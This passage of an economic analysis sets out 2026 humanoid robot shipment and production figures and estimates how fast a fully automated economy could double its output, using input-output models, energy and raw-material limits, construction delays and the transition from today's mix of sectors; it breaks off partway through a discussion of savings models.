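Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that build robots, though they accept that such robots would shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. The effect before 2030 is probably modest. By their figures, manufacturers can find enough people to build and staff the factories, so replacing those people would not remove the main delays. Robots would help more if they let construction crews and reducer plants work around the clock.

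The assumption about hands is harder to accept. The ceiling of 500,000 is for a fairly basic humanoid without very dexterous hands. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that similar designs could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. If a robot needed three times as many reducers of every type, the current ceiling would fall to about 170,000, and the plausible range for 2030 would fall from 5–10 million to about 2–3 million. In practice, the extra reducers would be tiny ones for the fingers, which existing suppliers may not have the equipment to make in quantity.

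Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light manufacturing do not require full dexterity, and that good software can make up for crude hardware. They note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Their reply is reasonable for many jobs, but the Siemens engineers who tried that company's π0.5 model needed special fingertips and still missed their target. The demand shock also depends on robots that can do most manual work. A robot that can only move boxes would be easier to mass-produce, but fewer employers would want one, so the highest production figures and the unlimited demand may not apply to the same machine.

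Demand also depends on price. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and expects it to fall by about 20% each time production doubles. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $11,000. Estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40% per doubling, and at 5% the same robot would still cost about $60,000. That might be cheap enough to replace a worker in a rich country, but not in most of the world.

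### Production in late 2026

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 worldwide, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The head of another Chinese industry group said that China had shipped more than 40,000, but 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the group did not disclose how it counted.

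Counterpoint's series is the most useful for judging the trend because it now covers three quarters. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites Counterpoint's latest figures of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. The nine-month total is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. Growth from the average of the first two quarters to the third implies a doubling time of about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it fits Denain and Rivière's expectation that growth will ease. The third-quarter rate is equivalent to about 64,000 humanoids a year. If shipments doubled every ten months from now on, they would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

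Few of these robots do industrial work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that in the first half of the year more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and training-data collection, and another 19% guided visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places. The reason Denain and Rivière gave for distrusting the trend in 2025 therefore still applies.

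#### Capacity and actual output

Companies' capacity figures are much larger than their sales. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025 but sold 1,079 full-size ones that year, according to 廖. In 2026 it raised its shipment target for its Walker S series to 5,000, after delivering about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half. Its rival Unitree had a much smaller gap between production and sales in 2025, when it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

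Spare capacity like UBTECH's would let some companies respond to a demand shock before any new factory opened. It also means manufacturers have started to build ahead of demand, whereas in Denain and Rivière's scenario they spend much of the first year after the shock catching up.

In October 2025, Tesla planned to have a production line for a million Optimus robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In early May 2026, Tesla stopped making Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, and began installing robot lines in their place. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Optimus lines as under construction and warned that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

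By August, Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, about ten times as many as in the second quarter. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, takes this figure from a report by The Information, not from the company. Tesla kept most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. The robots working in its factories did specific programmed tasks under supervision. At 500 a week, Tesla would make 26,000 robots a year, less than 3% of the line's designed capacity.

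In October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that most of the production line was in place. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) quotes his estimate that reaching full production would take "a year, maybe longer". *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that outside customers will have to wait until around the end of 2027. Tesla first wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and generate training data. The company also plans a factory in Texas to make 10 million robots a year, but it has not published how many it makes now (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

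The Fremont conversion supports Denain and Rivière on construction times but suggests that they allow too little time afterwards for increasing production. Tesla was making hundreds of robots a week within about four months of building its last Model S, faster than the 6 to 10 months they allow for converting a car plant. But it will need at least 17 months from the end of car production to reach the full rate of a million robots a year, if it ever does. That rate is doubtful because, at the density Denain and Rivière use, it would need about 11 million square feet, twice the area of Tesla's Texas plant, and Tesla is using the space left by two low-volume cars.

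Part of the delay comes from an unfinished design. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the part in shortest supply limits output. Musk has said that no supply chain existed for many of them, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. The hand is the hardest part to design, because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, and the custom gears are still not reliable enough. If robots could already do most manual work, companies would have solved many of these problems and could expand faster than Tesla has.

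Durability could still limit the number of robots in use. Musk wants to be sure that an Optimus does not wear out after a month of work. If robots lasted only a month, a factory that made a million a year would keep about 83,000 working at any time, and all its output would go to replacing worn-out ones.

IDC expects companies to ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, about half the low end of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. The two figures are compatible if robots improve gradually and demand rather than production capacity limits shipments. IDC's figure is more humanoids than current reducer production can supply, so reducer makers will have to expand to meet IDC's forecast even without a sudden jump in demand.

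## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

Denain and Rivière's forecast leaves out robots that build robots, because people could staff the first few waves of factories. Over a longer period, such robots would matter a great deal because they would remove the main limit on how fast economies now grow.

That limit is labour, because a factory owner who buys more machines needs more people to run them, and the workforce grows slowly. In a common version of the production function, capital has a weight of one third and the elasticity is one. Doubling the machines without adding workers then raises output by only 26% but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Eventually, an extra machine adds too little output to cover the cost of replacing it. Binder points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces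 worn-out capital.

Under full automation, machines can do every mental and physical task that production requires. The workers are then robots and chips, which are capital goods that factories can make more of. An economy that doubles all its machines, including these workers, doubles its output and can then double both again.

This kind of growth comes from copying and needs no new ideas. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, whereas automating research alone might not. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that growth might also accelerate, because a larger economy produces more innovation. If labour can expand along with capital, each round of expansion then raises output by more than the last. Epoch AI considers this strong but not conclusive evidence, because other bottlenecks may also shape today's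 growth rates. Holding technology fixed shows how fast the economy could grow through copying alone.

### From one sector to many

Suppose machines worth 100 make new machines worth 50 each year, while machines worth 6 wear out. The growth rate is output per unit of capital minus the rate of wear, which is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44, or 44% a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles every 1.6 years. All the growth rates that follow are also continuous.

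A real economy has to make many things in the right proportions. Steel mills need electricity, power plants need steel, and both need buildings. To sustain growth at rate g, the output of every sector has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each sector's yearly output, none of which goes to households. Ax is the output that other production uses up, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out capital. B records how much capital each sector needs per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital needed for every sector to grow at rate g.

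The maximum growth rate is the g that satisfies this equation with no negative outputs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it, so economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate. Rearranging the equation gives x = g(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx, where I is the identity matrix, so the maximum growth rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B. The corresponding eigenvector gives the mix of sectors that can sustain this rate.

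A two-sector economy shows how this works. One sector makes machines and the other makes materials:

- Each unit of machines uses up 0.4 units of materials, and each unit of materials uses up 0.2.
- Producing one unit a year takes 1 unit of machines in the machine sector and 2 in the materials sector.
- Six per cent of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy makes 100 machines a year, it needs 50 units of materials, 40 for the machine sector and 10 for the materials sector. Each sector has 100 machines. Of the 100 new machines, 12 replace worn-out ones and 88 add to the stock of 200, so the economy again grows at 0.44 a year.

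If ores get worse and the materials sector needs twice as many machines, the maximum falls to 0.27. If engineers instead halve the number of machines needed to make machines, it rises to 0.61. Even if making machines took no machines, the maximum would be only 0.94, because the materials sector would still need machines. Improving one sector therefore helps less and less unless the others improve too.

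### Two quick estimates

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could double if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies, but physical technology stayed the same. They use two methods, and both give a doubling time of about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar first estimate how fast factories could reproduce themselves by comparing what they produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about 48% of the value of their physical capital, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that the time needed to build complex factories and the cost of robot labour would lengthen this, but that running day and night would more than make up for it. They then allow for a two- to fourfold gain from very capable AI running the factories,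 which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

This is a sensible first calculation, but it covers only manufacturing. Factories buy ore, electricity and buildings from other sectors, which would have to expand their capital too. The two- to fourfold gain also overlaps with the gain from AI-directed factories, and the evidence that AI direction would bring such large improvements is weak.

The second route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot does six times as much work, because it works three times the hours and AI directs it with the skill of the best workers. A robot that cost $100,000 would then earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months.

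Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too fast. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that makes it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would have only about a year to recover that cost, so the charge would be ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. These problems ease at a doubling time of one to two years, which Davidson and Hadshar then halve because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

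Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second route. Another weakness is that a robot can earn $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce. As robots multiply, the value of an hour's work falls, and the limit becomes how quickly the economy can make everything else that robots need. They are tentative about the doubling time. In their main text they suggest about a year, but they end their appendix with "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

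### Binder's calculation

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Binder replaces these rough ratios with a calculation for the whole economy. He uses 398 sectors from the 2017 American input-output tables, the latest detailed official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. He combines these with government estimates of each industry's equipment, buildings and depreciation, and adds roads, water systems and public power, which raise total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

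Binder then removes human workers and adds two sectors to replace them. One makes robot bodies at $30,000 each. A robot works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each. The other runs data centres, which supply the computing for office work and robot control. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations per second would plausibly match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. It costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling.

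The table gives the maximum growth rate per year. Binder revised the figures in May 2026, which lowered them moderately.

| How plants operate | Free labour | Robots and compute at central cost | At ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours and output | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
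| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Under the central cost estimates, the economy would double in 1.2 years at current operating hours, or in about ten and a half months if plants ran around the clock. Binder thinks an economy of robots would fall somewhere between the last two rows. Robots could do maintenance quickly, but machines would still need time to cool and cutting tools would wear out.

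Robots and data centres have little effect on growth at the central cost estimates because they account for only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. In the revised figures, with plants running around the clock, a tenfold increase in their cost cuts the growth rate by more than 40% and lengthens the doubling time to a year and a half, though growth would still be far faster than in any economy today. Binder had written in his August essay that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

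The result is not peculiar to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have known problems, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The US rate is also 0.54 by this method, compared with 0.61 using the detailed tables.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of sectors for growth, with machinery at 16 times its present share of output and construction at four times its present share. Moving from today's mix would take years, and any output that people consume would slow growth further.

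### Raw materials and energy

Rapid growth would exhaust the best mines and wells first. Binder models this by increasing the capital that mining needs per unit of output and recalculating the growth rate, which starts at 0.79.

Metals would limit growth only slightly. Mining is a small part of the economy, and iron, the most important metal for machines and buildings, is abundant. Copper is harder to replace. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's capital would require mining about as much again. Mines would then need about 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as they do today, and about 3.3 times as much once the economy was ten times its current size. Ores in that larger economy would be close to 0.1% copper. Below that level, copper atoms are dispersed in ordinary rock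 instead of concentrated in separate mineral grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment if the equipment is made somewhat larger. Binder estimates that worse ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a more serious limit. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that building enough capital to double the economy would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that making the economy five times as large would take more than the world has. Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but Binder says burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

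An economy that kept growing would therefore have to switch to electricity from other sources. Solar and nuclear plants need more capital for the energy they supply, which slows growth. These are Binder's estimates with plants running around the clock and equipment at projected 2030 costs:

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
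| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar without storage would allow a rate of 0.68, but factories that run all night could not rely on it. Binder has since agreed with a reader that even four hours of storage is too little for reliable power, so 0.45 may be too high for solar. The 0.79 figure is best read as a rate for the first few doublings. Over a longer period, an economy that used current technology and stopped burning fossil fuels would grow at less than two-thirds of that rate.

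### Delays

The calculation so far assumes that capital becomes productive as soon as a factory makes it. In practice, steel may sit in a half-finished building for months. This delay matters little when the economy is growing slowly, but in an economy that doubles every year, a one-year delay leaves capital idle for a full doubling.

A simple equation shows the effect. Suppose an economy would grow at 0.8 a year without delays, and all new capital takes T years to start working. Then

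g = 0.8e^(−gT)

The exponential appears because capital that starts work today was produced T years ago, when the economy was smaller. Growth falls to about 0.59 per year with a half-year delay, and to about 0.38 with a two-year delay, a doubling time of 1.8 years. This simplified calculation ignores wear and gives buildings and machines the same delay, but it comes close to Binder's full calculation, which gives 0.58 when both take half a year.

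The delay that matters for growth is the average time between buying materials and opening the factory, which is shorter than the construction time. Builders buy materials as they go, so if a factory takes six months to build, the average beam or machine is bought about three months before the factory opens. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish factories in three to six months, close to the fastest projects today. For a chip factory that takes four to five years to build, the average delay would be more than two years.

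Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.59 per year with plants running around the clock, after allowing for depletion and for average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. To account for both worse ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels, he doubles the capital that mining needs. That adjustment is too small, because his own figure for solar with batteries is 0.45 before any delay. Applying the simple equation to 0.45 with a delay of three to six months gives 0.37 to 0.41, or a doubling every 1.7 to 1.9 years. This agrees with Binder's August essay, which says an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one.

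### How growth could speed up

#### Changing how factories work

The 2017 tables describe an economy where labour is expensive and factories are full of people. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how much faster growth could be if machines used other methods, past or present. He starts from 0.68, the result of a version of the earlier calculation with separate delays for each sector and no waiting for permits.

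The most certain gain comes from removing things that only people need, such as offices, canteens, drivers' cabs and personnel departments, which raises the rate to 0.88. Binder adds three less certain changes. AI could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Factories could use more labour and fewer machines, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of a human wage. And manufacturers could make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, because by the time it wears out it will be a tiny fraction of the capital stock. With all four changes the rate reaches 1.28, or 1.41 if engineers can cut the capital in each type of equipment as far as Binder thinks possible.

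Older production methods could help too. Binder applied the free-labour calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed per unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment is a bad investment when workers are expensive, but a good one when they cost almost nothing. Binder found 97 products comparable across the years and used a computer to choose the best method for each from five years. Using only the most reliable comparisons, and without the human overheads, this gives 1.12. Using all the comparable products and the other changes he could combine with them gives 1.69 to 1.84.

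His central estimate is a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The higher figures rest on extrapolating far beyond the data. For example, studies of how easily companies can swap machines for workers rely on small changes in wages, not a fall of over 90%. Delays also reduce growth more when the underlying rate is higher. In the simple equation, doubling the underlying rate from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth from 0.59 to 0.98 with a half-year delay, but only from 0.38 to 0.54 with a two-year delay.

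Binder did not recalculate the effects of depletion for these methods, and those effects could be large. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an economy without the human overheads a maximum rate of 1.15 before delays. The rate falls to 0.48 if the economy runs on electricity from present-day solar panels instead of fossil fuels. Doubling in four to eight months therefore requires either a great deal of fossil fuel or much better energy equipment.

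#### Lighter solar power

In the fourth part, Binder also designs such equipment on paper. A present-day solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy used to make it, mostly because it has to survive decades outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months would not need panels to last that long. Binder describes a thin plastic solar film that workers unroll and staple to the ground, with batteries made largely from iron ore, all built to last one year. With 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, the system would produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. After including the factories that build it and the time to move materials, Binder finds energy production could double in ten days to a month.

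Nobody has built such a system. The solar cells have reached the necessary efficiency only in laboratories, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. The design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, five to six times current world power use, though Binder suggests substitutes or other sources for both.

If energy were free, the maximum rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then set the limit. Binder also thinks vehicles, robots and chips could hold growth back more than energy, since they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing, which are hard to analyse from basic physics.

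#### Experience curves

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. If the cost of making robots and the equipment that produces them halves, the same economy can make twice as many and its growth rate doubles.

Costs fall faster with experience in some industries than in others. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. Computer hardware and similar products take 1 to 2.5 doublings, energy technologies 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. They found only one estimate for robots, a single doubling, from an investment firm that does not publish its data. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Todd's assumption that costs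 fall 20% with each doubling implies about three doublings.

If the number of machines takes one year to double at first, and that doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years. The next three would take a year and a half, and the three after that would take nine months. In a little over five years, there would be about 500 times as many machines.

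That arithmetic assumes that everything in the supply chain improves at the same speed. In the two-sector example, growth could never exceed 0.94 unless the materials sector also improved, however cheap machines became. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital that improves slowly could hold back the rest. The curves also describe learning over years or decades, when engineers could see how each generation of equipment failed before designing the next. If a factory doubles its output in a few months, its engineers have less time to learn from the last doubling.

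#### Comparisons with living things

Estimates of doubling times of days or weeks come from comparisons with biology. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so things with brains and bodies can reproduce that quickly. They suggest that robots might eventually do the same.

They also calculate whether robots could become that fast before their numbers reached the Earth's limits. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, it could support 10^14 of them. That is about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. Extending the experience curves over such an increase cuts the doubling time from one year to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones, and less than a second on the most optimistic ones. The last result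 is absurd and shows that the curves cannot continue that far.

The biological comparison is also loose. A fly finds its food in its surroundings and makes only more flies, whereas an industrial economy has to make power lines, furnaces and chips. Algae can double in a couple of hours, but as Binder points out, they cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things at the molecular scale) might avoid some of these limits, but nobody knows how to build it, so doubling in days is much more speculative than doubling in a year.

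### Problems with the estimates

Binder's result shows how fast an economy could grow after full automation, not whether full automation will happen. A reader who reposted Binder's podcast interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on a discussion forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026), in which potential output also doubles every year, assumes that AI and human labour are interchangeable. On that assumption, any remaining bottleneck means that AI has not yet reached the required level. This is consistent, but it moves the disagreement to whether AI will ever be interchangeable with human labour.

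#### Dollars and physical quantities

The input-output tables record dollars, but reproducing machines takes steel, electricity and parts. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough for dollars to follow physical quantities closely. He cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method and in 1945 used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but Leontief was looking five years ahead in an economy where people still did the work. Binder applies the method to an economy where machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1% and prices would be very different.

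The tables may also overstate growth because Binder measures capital at its value after depreciation. A 20-year-old factory building might be worth half as much as a new one but hold just as many machines. A fast-growing economy would have mostly new buildings and would have to produce the full value of each. To the extent that old capital works as well as new capital, the tables understate how much capital the economy would need.

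#### Methods designed for people

Binder presents the 2017 methods as a cautious assumption, because factories designed for machines should need less capital. That is probably right for a mature robot economy, but robots in the first automated factories would have to do jobs designed for human hands. This can require extra equipment, as it did in the Siemens packing trial.

Robots also have to last long enough to be cheaper than workers. At $30,000, a robot that works for a year costs about a tenth as much as the four workers it replaces. A robot that wears out in a month, which Musk wants to avoid with Optimus, would cost $360,000 a year, more than the workers. The column with tenfold costs is therefore a better guide to early robots. With plants running around the clock, it gives a doubling time of a year and a half before accounting for depletion and delays.

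#### Advanced chips

One reader of Binder's first post thought the main obstacle might be doubling advanced chip production every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he accepted that he might have missed a bottleneck because the tables group advanced chips into a larger sector.

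His argument about lead times works if the chip industry can grow like any other. Suppose chips and the factories that make them account for 2% of all the capital the economy needs, and take two and a half years to start working. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, this delay slows growth as much as needing about 4.5 times as much of that capital would. The 2% becomes 9%, which raises the total capital needed by about 7% and slows overall growth by about 6%.

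The reader replied that this assumes the disputed claim that enough spending can rapidly expand a very complex industry with long lead times. The input-output method cannot settle the dispute, because it lets every sector grow as fast as its inputs allow. It cannot represent a skill that takes time to acquire, such as the learning from real wafers that the Samsung engineer describes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*.

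If wafer capacity kept growing and chips kept improving at their late-2026 pace, AI computing power would double about every 19 months once AI chips took up most of the advanced production lines. That is a continuous rate of about 0.43 a year, roughly half of Binder's 0.79. More than two-thirds of that growth would come from better chips, which Binder's calculation leaves out. If every robot needed a fixed amount of computing power, the robot economy could not grow faster than its supply of computing power for long, so these trends would have to speed up considerably to sustain Binder's rate.

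Chips might not limit growth for a while, because AI companies would already own many of them. On Binder's central estimate, one AI chip can do the thinking of about 16 workers, so about 60 million chips could do the thinking of a billion. But estimates of how much computing it takes to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. If it takes a hundred times more than the central estimate, matching a billion workers would need about six billion chips. One reader suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first, which fits an economy that starts with a surplus of chips and slowly uses it up.

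Another reader asked whether only the most advanced chips would be scarce, since factories for older chips should be easier to copy. If robots could run on those, a shortage of the newest chips would matter much less.

Binder said it should be easy to treat chips separately in the calculation. The tables already list semiconductors separately, but the capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so he has to assign chip factories the average capital requirement of their wider industry. Better figures for chip factories and lithography machines, each with its own construction delay, would show whether chips are as small a part of the economy as he believes, but not how long it takes to get a new factory producing working chips.

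## How long the transition from today's economy would take

An economy can double every year only if it mostly makes things that help it grow. Construction, machinery and metals account for about 7% of American output today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts their share at about half in an economy growing at its maximum rate. Even if robots that could do any job went on sale tomorrow, nobody could turn a shopping centre into a steel mill. Robot makers would need more machine tools, and so would the firms that make those tools. The first doubling would therefore take much longer than later ones.

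### A simple model

Suppose investors set up an automated sector alongside the ordinary economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at rate g. The ordinary economy, with a constant yearly output of Y, also supplies it with new capital worth a share s of that output:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Let v be the number of years of output that capital is worth. The automated sector produces as much as the whole original economy once K reaches vY. Total output has then doubled, and solving for t gives

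t = ln(1 + gv/s)/g

American capital is worth about three years of output, and about 13% of output goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit for s, because the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that an automated factory cannot use. With s at 13% and g at 0.6, output doubles after about 4.5 years. Doubling takes 8.7 years if investors put in only 1% of output, and 12.5 years if they put in 0.1%. Reducing the initial investment 130-fold less than triples the wait, because the automated sector soon builds most of its own capital. Halving g to 0.3 has a large effect by comparison, raising the wait from 4.5 years to 6.9.

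A v of three is too high for the automated sector itself. To grow at 0.6 a year, the sector has to make new capital worth 60% of its stock every year, so its capital can be worth at most about 1.7 years of output. Using 1.7 shortens the wait at s = 13% from 4.5 years to 3.6. But other simplifications make the wait look too short. The model ignores construction delays and treats all investment as equally useful, although much of that 13% is housing.

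### Binder's model of 71 sectors

Binder also works through the transition in more detail, using the 2017 input-output tables grouped into 71 sectors. If plants run around the clock, this grouping lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.71.

In the model, an imaginary planner repeatedly decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner can leave a factory idle but cannot get more from a sector than its installed capital allows. New capital must come from output that industries and households don't use. A computer finds the plan that makes the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, with its sectors in the proportions that grow fastest.

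The planner's goal makes little difference over a long enough period. Someone who ultimately wanted as many shoes as possible would still do best to build steel mills and machine shops first and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by joining the motorway even if it is off the direct route.

Binder holds household consumption, and so living standards, at today's level. He also keeps net exports constant, so all the extra capital has to come from American factories. Every sector keeps its 2017 methods, except that robots and computing replace workers.

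Some sectors take much longer to double than others. Machinery and metals take only months, because the economy makes so little of them now that redirecting a small part of other production has a big effect. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity, are the slowest of the sectors that matter for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity to redirect to them, and power plants need a lot of capital for what they produce. Since everything else uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

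| Operating hours | Years until output doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Around the clock, with normal maintenance | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At current hours, the second doubling takes 1.9 years and the third takes 1.5. The third is close to the 1.3 years implied by the maximum growth rate, because by then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. Robots and computing again add little to the total. Even if labour were free, the first doubling would take 4.1 years.

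The number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, with plants running around the clock. The early growth broadly matches Epoch AI's forecasts of robot production. The 2.4-year figure is questionable, though, because plants start running around the clock on the first day, when there are hardly any robots, so people would have to work the extra shifts. Binder expects the boom to draw more people into factories at first, but filling night shifts across the whole economy at once would be difficult, so the first doubling would probably fall between the two rows.

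#### Construction delays

These figures assume that new capital starts work immediately. With plants running around the clock, an average delay of six months lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a delay of a year lengthens it to 5.6. Delays slow the change in the mix of sectors and also reduce the growth rate afterwards.

Binder thinks an average delay of about four to six months is realistic for robot crews that work day and night, which gives a first doubling in about four years. Most factories today take one to two years to build, and the average delay is about half the build time. The four-year figure therefore assumes that construction is at least as fast as today's quicker projects from the start, when people would still be doing most of the building.

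#### Dismantling what already exists

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in sectors that could be smaller in a fast-growing economy. The planner could in principle scrap some shops and offices and reuse the parts. Binder finds that this would bring the first doubling forward by a few months at most, even on unrealistically generous assumptions about how much crews could recover. People are already using most of the buildings, and houses contain little that would help equip a factory. Asking households to delay buying cars and appliances would also free up very little, since durable goods are less than 2% of consumption in the tables.

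### How much people would consume

The planner invests more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. No country has come near such a share in peacetime, and private investment in the United States is about 18% of output. Binder accepts that no real economy would keep consumption flat for so long while production multiplied, so he also limits the share that the planner can invest. Consumption still cannot fall below today's level. The table gives the number of years until utilities double, with plants running around the clock.

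| Maximum share invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Raising the investment limit above about 70% makes no difference, because the factories that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Even with a limit of 20%, close to what Americans invest now, utilities double in under six years if there are no delays. This is possible because the planner directs every spare dollar to whatever speeds up growth, whereas most investment today replaces worn-out capital or builds homes.

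Consumption matters more for later doublings. With a half-year delay, the economy needs another 2.3 years to double again if it invests up to 50% of its output, and 3.2 years if it invests up to 30%. Households would do well either way. Binder calculates that if a mature automated economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the flow of goods and services to people would double every 20 months.

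Economists usually estimate how much people would choose to save with a model named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. It gives a growth rate of

(g − ρ)/η

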